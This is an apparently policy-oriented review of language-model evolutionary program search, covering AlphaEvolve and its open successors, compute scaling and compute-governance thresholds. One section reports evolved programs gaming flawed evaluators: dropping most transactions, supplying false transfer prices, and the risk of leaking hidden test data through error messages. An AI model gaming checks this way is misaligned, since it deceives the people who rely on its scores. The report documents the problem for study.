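One weakness of language models as mutation operators is that they repeat themselves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models change a program repeatedly, with no selection between steps. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation did not produce comparable repetition. Selection in a real search changes what the model works from, but designers still have to work to keep the candidates varied.

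### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a small image classifier:

1. **Choose parents.** The system draws one program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration. In the example, the program to improve labels 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier one labels 79.6%.
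2. **Build the prompt.** The system puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. **Generate a change.** The language model replies with passages of code to find and new passages to replace them. In the example it makes the classifier larger, so that it can learn more complex features, and switches to a better training algorithm.
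4. **Evaluate.** The system applies the change and runs the new program. It can begin with easy tests, so that only promising candidates go on to the slow ones.
5. **Store.** The new program and its scores go into the database, where later cycles can draw on them.

Many of these cycles run at the same time. A bad idea from the model does little harm, because the evaluator gives it a low score and the search moves on. Running the model counts as inference compute, and the evaluator also uses compute, sometimes a lot. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate.

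### Keeping the candidates varied

If every cycle started from the best program so far, the search would soon be making small changes to one idea. A common remedy is to choose parent programs at random, favoring those with a higher rank. In the open-source system CodeEvolve (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, *CODEEVOLVE*, 2025), one operator picks each program with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With four programs, the best would be picked 48% of the time and the worst 12%.

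Most systems also divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. CodeEvolve copies good programs to neighbouring islands. In a test on packing 32 circles into a square, it beat AlphaEvolve's result only when the islands formed a ring. It did worse when the islands were completely isolated. It also did worse when every island was connected to every other, presumably because one good idea then took over all of them.

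CodeEvolve's islands also keep a MAP-Elites-style archive, with a grid based on features of the program, such as properties of its code or its running time. Without the archive, CodeEvolve again failed to beat AlphaEvolve on the 32-circle problem.

Using a mix of several models, called an ensemble, also adds variety. The original AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues found in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that using only strong models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheap one. They suspect the cheap model helps because its ideas, though usually worse, are different.

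### Packing 26 circles into a square

Fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 has become a standard test for these systems. The circles can differ in size but can't overlap, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. An obvious attempt is five rows of five circles, each with a radius of 0.1, and one tiny circle in a gap between four of them. The radii then add up to about 2.541.

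Scoring a packing takes a tiny fraction of a second. The evaluator checks that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii.

The search usually does better when it evolves a program that looks for good arrangements of the circles than when it evolves their positions and sizes directly. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore set off millions of quick trials on an ordinary processor. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score highest early in a run, before programs that make fine adjustments overtake them.

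ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, found a program that beat AlphaEvolve's packing after trying only 150 programs. According to Sakana AI's paper *ShinkaEvolve*, the program first lays the circles out in a spiral, then adjusts them in small steps that increase the total. It sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to get out of dead ends. CodeEvolve and ThetaEvolve also beat AlphaEvolve's packing, and ThetaEvolve trains its language model during the search.

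| Source of the packing | Sum of the radii |
|---|---|
| Rows of five, plus one tiny circle | 2.541 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 models | 2.63597 |
| CodeEvolve with an open-weight model, and ThetaEvolve | 2.63598 |

AlphaEvolve raised the record by about 0.07%, and the later systems added about 0.005% to that. The best packings may be so close to perfect that little improvement is possible. The later teams also had the advantage of knowing from AlphaEvolve that a better packing existed and that this kind of search could find it. The problem is therefore a good test of whether a system works, but results on it are weak evidence of how much such systems can achieve.

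### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines can wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, where there are about 3^1,600 possibilities to search, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

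FunSearch evolved only the function that gave each point a priority. People had written the rest of the program, which went through the points in order of priority and added each one that broke no rule. The search needed about a million samples from its language model, typically using 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators. The evaluators would fit on five ordinary servers with no AI chips, so rules based on tracking AI chips would not cover the evaluation.

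The discovered programs were short enough for people to learn from. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that one program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and they used that symmetry to improve substantially on what the search had found alone.

AlphaEvolve works on the same principle but can handle much larger programs. Novikov and colleagues compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
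|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many AI chips if needed |
| Effect of a stronger model | no benefit | better results |

The last row matters for compute governance because AlphaEvolve depends more than FunSearch did on a capable model, and training such a model takes the kind of large run that regulators already watch.

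### AlphaEvolve's main results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method for 2×2 matrices that uses 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to build up larger matrices. The new method can be applied this way, and the saving grows each time. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it avoids about 10% of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs, though additions also take time.

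The search started from a standard program for this kind of problem and reached the new method after 15 mutations. AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of 54 matrix sizes, tied it for 38 and did worse for two. Another group independently matched one of the 14 improvements at about the same time.

The scheduling result is simpler and more useful. Google's data centres use software called Borg to assign jobs to machines. When a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, nothing can use those processors until a job ends. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines able to take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the function is:

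score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processing power and half of its memory. Another machine scores about −4.5 if the job would take 90% of its processing power and 30% of its memory, so Borg would rank the first machine higher. The last two terms penalise lopsided use, which leaves resources stranded.

Google's engineers scored AlphaEvolve's candidate programs in a simulator that used records of past workloads, checked the best one on newer workloads, and then deployed it across Google's data centers. The program recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers chose it over a neural network because it performed better and they could read its code. AlphaEvolve also slightly shortened the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on.

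Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems. The system again rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and running the language model on an easy one cost a few dollars. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a general pattern, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

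Georgiev and colleagues say that experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with older methods. They also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when a problem had no smooth score, meaning one that rises slightly when a candidate gets slightly better. Avida showed the same difficulty when only the hardest function earned a reward.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes a year of the system's wider use. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also generated quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and a logistics company used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient. Google DeepMind chose which successes to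 report and gave no count of failures, but the results come from enough different fields to show that the method works on more than mathematical puzzles.

Other systems have since improved some of AlphaEvolve's records. CodeEvolve matched or beat it on five of nine test problems, mostly by tiny margins, while AlphaEvolve stayed ahead on both hexagon-packing problems and both problems from analysis. AI systems have also done much more in mathematics than improve such records. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding problem. A search like AlphaEvolve's suits questions whose answer is an object that a program can score, but many of the deepest questions require a proof.

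### Open versions, and agents that run experiments

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but within months other groups had published similar systems. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation with the same main parts, including islands and an archive. ShinkaEvolve aims to need fewer samples by discarding new programs that are too similar to old ones before testing them, and by learning during a run which language model gives the best suggestions. CodeEvolve sometimes has a model rewrite the prompt as well as the program, so the prompts evolve too. Anyone can download these systems, so restricting access to AlphaEvolve would do little to stop the method from spreading.

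In all of these systems, the model normally writes each candidate in a single reply and can't test it first. Several systems from 2026 instead use an agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of each island for the whole run. Before submitting a program, the agent can write and run up to ten experiments. The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical version that couldn't run experiments.

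One test was bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must fit them into as few bins as possible. The agents knew how the sizes were distributed but couldn't see the cases used for scoring. The table shows how far the final programs exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins on new cases not used in the search. Each range spans the averages for three language models.

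| Method | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|
| Best Fit, a simple traditional rule | 5.8% |
| Rule discovered by FunSearch | 5.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 5.0–5.5% |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.1–5.6% |
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9–4.1% |

One run shows that the gain came from analyzing where Best Fit wasted space. The agent ran Best Fit on 400 test sequences it had made up and found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin at any given level would end up wasting, turned the estimate into a new rule, and tuned the rule on its own sequences. The first program it submitted cut the excess on the hidden cases from 6.6% to 5.4%.

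Experiments also helped on a job-scheduling task and in recovering equations from data. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 of 12 equations, compared with six for the version without experiments, although each method had only one run per equation. The bin-packing and scheduling runs cost at most about $4.50 each in language-model fees.

Agents could matter most where formal scoring is slow or expensive, because they need much less of it. In five of six comparisons, AgenticEvolve needed no more than 20 evaluations to match the quality OpenEvolve reached after 180 iterations. But the agent could only do this because it had an easy way to imitate the real test. If the real test is a laboratory experiment, the agent can't run 400 substitute tests of its own.

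### What the method needs, and what people still do

This kind of search requires a trained model, and the quality of that model affects the results. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved with better underlying models. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on a harder problem, a cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions that a stronger model could.

The evaluator is often harder to get. Mathematics and software offer many problems that a program can score, but Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade candidates for qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but its developers didn't design it to rely on these grades. Such grades are of limited use when the model can't predict whether an idea would work in a laboratory.

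An evaluator must also be hard to cheat. In the matrix problem, the evaluator rounded the numbers to whole or half values so that a nearly correct method couldn't pass as an exact one. Peng and colleagues limited what agents could see when a program failed, because a program could otherwise have used its error messages to leak data from the hidden tests.

People did much of the thinking before each search began. They knew how to restate the search for faster matrix multiplication as a problem with a number to minimise. Google already had the simulator and the records of past workloads. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the mathematical problems on which the original AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to pose them. Agents now do some of the work between evaluations, but a person still has to decide what counts as success and write a program to measure it.

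## How do results improve as more compute is spent on search?

More compute usually improves the results of a search, but on most tasks that researchers have measured, the gains soon become small. On many of these tasks, evolutionary search does little better than asking the same model for many separate solutions, given the same amount of compute. Some tasks and models are exceptions, and nobody can yet predict which. This matters for compute governance because search on an existing model can replace a large training run only if extra inference compute keeps adding capability.

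A developer can use more compute by extending one run, starting more independent runs and keeping the best result, or using a stronger model to propose changes. Published results often don't distinguish between these. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He et al., 2026) notes that the reported compute for a run ranges from about 150 model calls, for ShinkaEvolve, to 204,800 candidates, for ThetaEvolve. Most reports give only the best result from an unstated number of runs, so readers can't tell how well another run is likely to do.

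### Longer runs and more runs

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research measured the first two uses of compute separately. They tested each of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 independent runs per task and 200 iterations per run. The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search as it goes), all using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Because the team logged every score, it could calculate the expected result for any smaller number of runs or iterations.

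The table shows how much the expected best score rose when the team used 40 times the compute, keeping the best of 40 runs instead of doing just one. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The fifth task, transaction scheduling, is not in the table because a flaw in its evaluator distorted the scores.

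| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Circle packing | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Heilbronn problem | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Cloudcast (planning cheap data transfers) | 14% | 53% | 6% |

Small percentage gains can matter in circle packing, where records improve by fractions of a percent. Single OpenEvolve runs averaged a score of 2.547, barely above the 2.541 achieved by arranging the circles in five simple rows. The best of 40 EvoX runs scored 2.636, about the same as AlphaEvolve.

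A single run doesn't reliably show which system is best. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led after one run and EvoX led after 40, while on Cloudcast EvoX went from last to first. The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts into runs also differed between systems. With 800 attempts on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of about 200 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

On the three software tasks, two of the nine combinations of method and task stopped improving early. EvoX gained nothing on PRISM after 60 iterations, and AdaEvolve gained nothing on transaction scheduling after 40. Neither is good evidence that evolutionary search stops producing new ideas, because EvoX had almost nothing left to gain and AdaEvolve had probably found the evaluator's flaw by then. In the other seven combinations, the best run length was between 83 and 171 iterations.

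### Why a long run can stall

One reason search stalls is repetition. Gurkan and colleagues found that when language models mutate programs, they often return to structures they have already visited. A typical chain of 300 mutations visited only about 10different structures. With random mutation instead of a language model, using the same programming language and starting programs, a chain visited about 143. Some of the language-model chains ended up alternating between two programs.

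The number of structures visited depended heavily on the prompt and the model. A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" led to about 140 structures, nearly as many as random mutation, while one asking for "a small mutation" led to fewer than two on average. GPT-5 mini with reasoning switched on visited as many as 225 structures, and Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as one.

These chains had no selection and used a tiny language for steering a simulated agent around a grid, so we can't infer from them how soon a real search will stall. They do suggest that with a poorly chosen prompt, many later iterations will use compute on programs the search has already tried.

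### Evolution against asking again

Independent sampling means asking a model for many separate solutions and keeping the best, without evolving them. Researchers often compare it with evolution using the same number of candidates for each, which unfairly favors evolution because its candidates take more compute.

An evolutionary candidate takes more compute than an independent sample because its prompt is longer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description. The prompt for an evolutionary candidate also contains the program to improve and some earlier programs, which tend to get longer as the run goes on. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined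 the logs of 600 runs and found that an evolutionary candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000, or about a sixth as many on average.

The team then compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, which gave sampling about six times as many attempts, and discarded programs that had exploited a flaw in an evaluator. Of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution won by 23–28% in three and by 5% or less in 11, and was slightly behind in one.

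| Task | Evolution's advantage at equal tokens |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM | about 0% |

Oved and colleagues think evolution helps on the Heilbronn problem because a good arrangement can keep improving through many small edits. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit and took far fewer tokens.

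Counting tokens instead of candidates changed the results less than the paper's title suggests. With the flawed programs removed, evolution's average advantage was small by either measure, at 9% for equal numbers of candidates and 7% for equal tokens.

The comparison also ended while evolution was still improving. The team had 8,000 independent samples per task and stopped when those ran out, so the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. By then, doubling the number of independent samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds, and a longer comparison would probably favour evolution more.

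How much evolution helps depends on the model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the pattern on the two mathematical tasks was much the same, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on the three software tasks was 30%. On Cloudcast it was 53–59%, whereas evolution had given GPT-5 mini almost no advantage there.

Small open models also gained from evolution. Xing and colleagues scored each result as a share of the best published one, and compared evolving over several generations with using all the model calls in a single batch. With 128 calls, evolution raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.12 on circle packing and by 0.10 on a second task, spacing 16 points evenly. With 512 calls, the same model was close to the record on the second task and evolution added only 0.016, although it still added 0.115 for a larger model. On tasks with a ceiling,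 evolution can reach a good score with fewer calls without ending much higher than a single batch.

All of these searches use very little compute by the standards of compute governance. Each combination in the IBM experiments took 40 runs, which together used 194 million tokens on average. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that would come to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, thirty million times less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

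### What a simple method can do with $20

Another simple alternative to evolutionary search is sequential conditioned sampling, which shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared it with independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method $20 per problem.

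Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Conditioned sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. But each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, and the IBM experiments give good reason to distrust single runs. AlphaEvolve also did much better on one problem, which was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while none of the $20 searches found more than 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so extra compute or knowledge could explain the gap.

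The information people gave the system often mattered more than its search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles towards the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

The clearest example is the uncertainty inequality, a problem in analysis where the aim is to lower a numerical bound. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered it to 0.3521, which suggests that this was close to the limit of what any search could find in that version of the problem. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and to make it easier to optimise. With another $20, all three methods reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem lowered the bound about twenty times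 as much as searching the old version had.

Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to stay competitive at much larger budgets. They cite a later study of mathematical proofs, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars. An AI company or a government could spend far more than that.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment to test which parts of evolutionary systems helped. They use "harness" for the rules that decide which earlier programs a model should work on next. They tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million candidates in total. Their baseline always has the model change the best program so far.

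After correction for multiple comparisons, no harness was reliably better than this baseline across the 12 combinations. The full OpenEvolve recipe, with its islands and archive, ranked last. Because the baseline is itself a simple form of evolution, this result is evidence against complicated harnesses but not against improving a program step by step.

### Moving compute to the best runs

A system can start several runs and give more compute to those that are going well, instead of fixing the number of runs and iterations in advance. This works only if early progress predicts the final result. Gupta and colleagues found that progress after a tenth of a run predicted the final ranking weakly, but progress by halfway predicted it well, with a correlation above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations.

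The best schedule tested started 12 runs with different harnesses, then cut them to five after a quarter of the full length, two at halfway, and one after three quarters. It used the same compute as five complete runs and scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline.

Xing and colleagues treated the choice of which run to continue as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Their system keeps ten runs going and usually gives the next call to the most promising one, but occasionally to one it has tried less. Its average score was 12.3% higher than that of the best island-based system, using the same model, prompt and number of calls. The gains were largest where runs varied most. On the Heilbronn problem, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.87 with the bandit and 0.74 with ShinkaEvolve, although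 the bandit's result has a standard error of 0.17.

Better allocation therefore makes search somewhat cheaper, and anyone can copy it. Neither experiment suggests savings on the scale of several orders of magnitude.

### A stronger model in the same search

In *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search*, Ono Filho (2026) kept the search loop fixed and changed the model. The task was to design a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that, when four numbers are drawn from it, the first three add up to less than twice the fourth. AlphaEvolve's published answer reaches a probability of 0.3890, and the best known answer reaches about 0.4007.

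A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop reached a score of 0.3816 after 600 attempts. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.3897 within about 100 attempts, then made no further progress for 17 generations. Part of Claude's lead came from using a finer numerical grid. On the laptop model's grid, Claude reached 0.3872. A newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched that score but needed 600 attempts. In this test, stronger models mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, and every model stopped improving before it reached the best known answer. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few runs on one problem.

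If a model is too weak, the search may never find a valid solution to improve on. Xing and colleagues compared two open models of the same size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the Heilbronn problem. With OpenEvolve and 512 calls per run, Qwen averaged 0.61 of the record score, while none of the ten Llama runs produced a valid arrangement. The bandit raised Qwen to 0.87 and Llama to only 0.44.

All the models in these comparisons had fixed weights. Test-time training instead uses compute to update a model's weights while it works on one problem, and may not stall in the same way.

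### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The experiments described so far used small budgets by an AI company's standards. OpenAI's search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, was far larger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's agents answered an open question about them by proving that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite.

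Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem, using a model that isn't available to the public. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

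That is about 13 million tokens per agent, and the total is nearly 700 times that of an average set of 40 runs in the IBM experiments. The search may still have used less compute than the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The model's size isn't public, but if it used a trillion parameters for every token, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would be below the threshold even if reading input made it ten times larger.

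This is strong evidence that a large search with a frontier model can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but much weaker evidence about how results improve with the size of the search. OpenAI's published figures don't show what 100 agents would have achieved, or 10,000 agents with a weaker model. The model may have mattered more than the number of agents. Axios reports that OpenAI considers the model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gave the model's "step change in performance" as one reason for launching the effort.

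Someone may also have pointed the agents towards a promising method, which would have left them much less to search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins, but also that the solution to the full problem followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The published figures also don't show how the agents shared their work, so the search may not have been evolutionary.

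### More search finds more flaws in the evaluator

The transaction-scheduling task in the IBM experiments shows how a rising score can mislead. A program had to order transactions in three workloads of 100 so that they finished as soon as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + t), where t was the finishing time. The best schedule that completed every transaction had a finishing time of 227, scoring 4,386.

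AdaEvolve produced a program that scored 21,277. The program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 297, which cut the finishing time to 46. The evaluator checked that the schedule contained no repeats, but not that it included every transaction.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. If each run has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one run does is about 40% with ten runs and 87% with 40. One successful run is enough, because the developer keeps the highest-scoring program. Oved and colleagues point out that a developer who did only one run could easily have missed the flaw.

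Selection then spreads the trick within a run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. Much of the later compute went into a program that didn't do the job. In the token comparison, AdaEvolve first appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five on this task, but the advantage fell to 2% after the team excluded incomplete schedules.

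Other flaws were less obvious. OpenEvolve's best transaction program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. On Cloudcast, some programs supplied false prices for their own data transfers. One of these had inflated EvoX's best score, so the 53% gain in the earlier table is probably too high. Oved and colleagues found no such programs on circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluator checks the finished arrangement directly.

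An evaluator can also give a program a high score because it got lucky. Gideoni and colleagues tested evolved scaffolds on questions from the AIME mathematics competition. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure, and the model here was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. On new questions, every evolved scaffold did worse than a majority vote, which means asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

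The search had picked scaffolds that happened to do well on a small test. Their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on the new questions, while the majority vote's fell by about five. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote. Retesting takes more compute, so a larger search has to use some of its compute to check candidates instead of generating them.

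A flawed evaluator will sooner or later reward useless programs, which limits what someone could gain by just adding compute to a harmful search. Selection can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Is there a scaling law for search?

In ordinary AI training, a scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the compute used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to plan large ones.

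The closest thing for evolutionary search comes from Xing and colleagues, who tested budgets of 8 to 512 model calls. For every model they tried, the best score rose smoothly with compute. They fitted this formula:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N

Here V is the score as a share of the published record, so 1 − V is the remaining gap. T is the number of generations, N is the number of candidates in each, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and one candidate per generation, doubling the number of generations cut the gap by about 34% on circle packing but only 13% on the point-spacing task. The point-spacing task did better with a balance between the number of generations and the number of candidates in each.

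Another of their results supports the bypass argument more directly. Larger models did better for the same number of calls, but their lead was much smaller for the same FLOP. On the point-spacing task, Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had nearly the same curve of performance against FLOP. If that held generally, a small model making many attempts could substitute for a larger one making few. But the models had to be good enough at the task to begin with, and the experiment did not include frontier models.

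Xing and colleagues call their formula descriptive rather than predictive. Its constants differ between tasks, and nobody knows how to find them for a new task without running the search. The formula also measures the distance to a known record, so it can't estimate how much compute a discovery beyond the record would take.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the evolution-scaling hypothesis, which holds that the best performance a system can reach keeps rising with the compute spent on evolving it. In their system, one model studies an agent's failures and writes tools and notes to help it, keeping only those that pass tests. On AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32% of the test tasks unaided and 64% with tools and notes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Performance kept improving as the number of evolution steps rose from 1 to 12,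 while a simpler method that stored past workflows soon levelled off. Using a stronger model to write the tools also improved performance.

These gains are more impressive in one way than a better circle packing, because they carried over to tasks the system had not practised on. But each extra step also gave the system ten more task attempts to learn from, so the extra experience may have helped as much as the extra compute. With only 50 test tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, and 12 steps is a short range from which to infer a law.

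The hypothesis is also partly true by definition. Lin and colleagues define the best performance as the maximum over all strategies that fit the budget. A larger budget allows every strategy that a smaller one does, so the maximum can't fall as the budget grows. It might not keep rising, though, and on a benchmark like AppWorld it can't exceed 100%.

Search does not yet have a scaling law comparable to those for training. There are smooth curves for particular tasks and models, but no formula predicts the result of a search a thousand times larger, or of the same search on a new problem. Knowing how much inference compute a group had used would not be enough for a regulator to predict the result. The regulator would also need to know which model the group ran, how good its evaluator was and how far the task rewarded small improvements.

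## How far can search take a small, openly available model?

With search, a small open model can beat the best results of human experts and of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on some problems, for about $500 per problem. Such a search uses a few millionths of the compute set as the EU's legal threshold, and anyone can download the model and the code. This is the strongest evidence that search could get around compute governance. However, every problem came with a program that could score each attempt, and someone else had already used about 100,000 times as much compute to train the model.

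### Training a model on a single problem

With fixed weights, as in AlphaEvolve, a model never gets any better at the problem itself. Test-time training lets it learn from its attempts by updating the weights during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built a version for research problems and called it TTT-Discover. Their main runs used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Each run repeats four steps 50 times:

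1. Choose eight earlier solutions to build on.
2. Have the model write 64 new attempts from each, which makes 512.
3. Run the attempts and score them.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

To save memory, step 4 trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to raise its average score. In a search for a record, the average doesn't matter, because one excellent solution is enough. TTT-Discover therefore trains the model to raise a different quantity:

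J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how much the highest scores count. Suppose a safe approach always scores 5, while a risky one scores 10 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary training would favour the safe approach. With β = 1, J is 5 for the safe approach and about 7.7 for the risky one, so TTT-Discover would favour the risky one. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training because a large β makes early training unstable, while a small β gives too weak a signal once improvements become tiny.

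The other main part is the rule for choosing which earlier solutions to extend, adapted from game-playing programs. Each solution gets a priority:

priority = Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best score the search has reached by extending this solution, or the solution's own score if the search hasn't extended it yet. P is larger for solutions that rank higher, and c is a constant. T is the number of extensions so far across the whole search, and n is the number that started from this solution or its descendants. After 99 extensions in total, a solution with n = 0 gets a bonus of 10cP, while one with n = 9 gets cP. The search therefore returns to good solutions but also keeps trying ones it has rarely extended.

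Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs on an AI chip. The kernel does a calculation used in AlphaFold, and the aim is to make it run faster.

| Version | Running time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, fixed weights | 2,061 |
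| Reuse, with weight updates that raise the average score | 1,986 |
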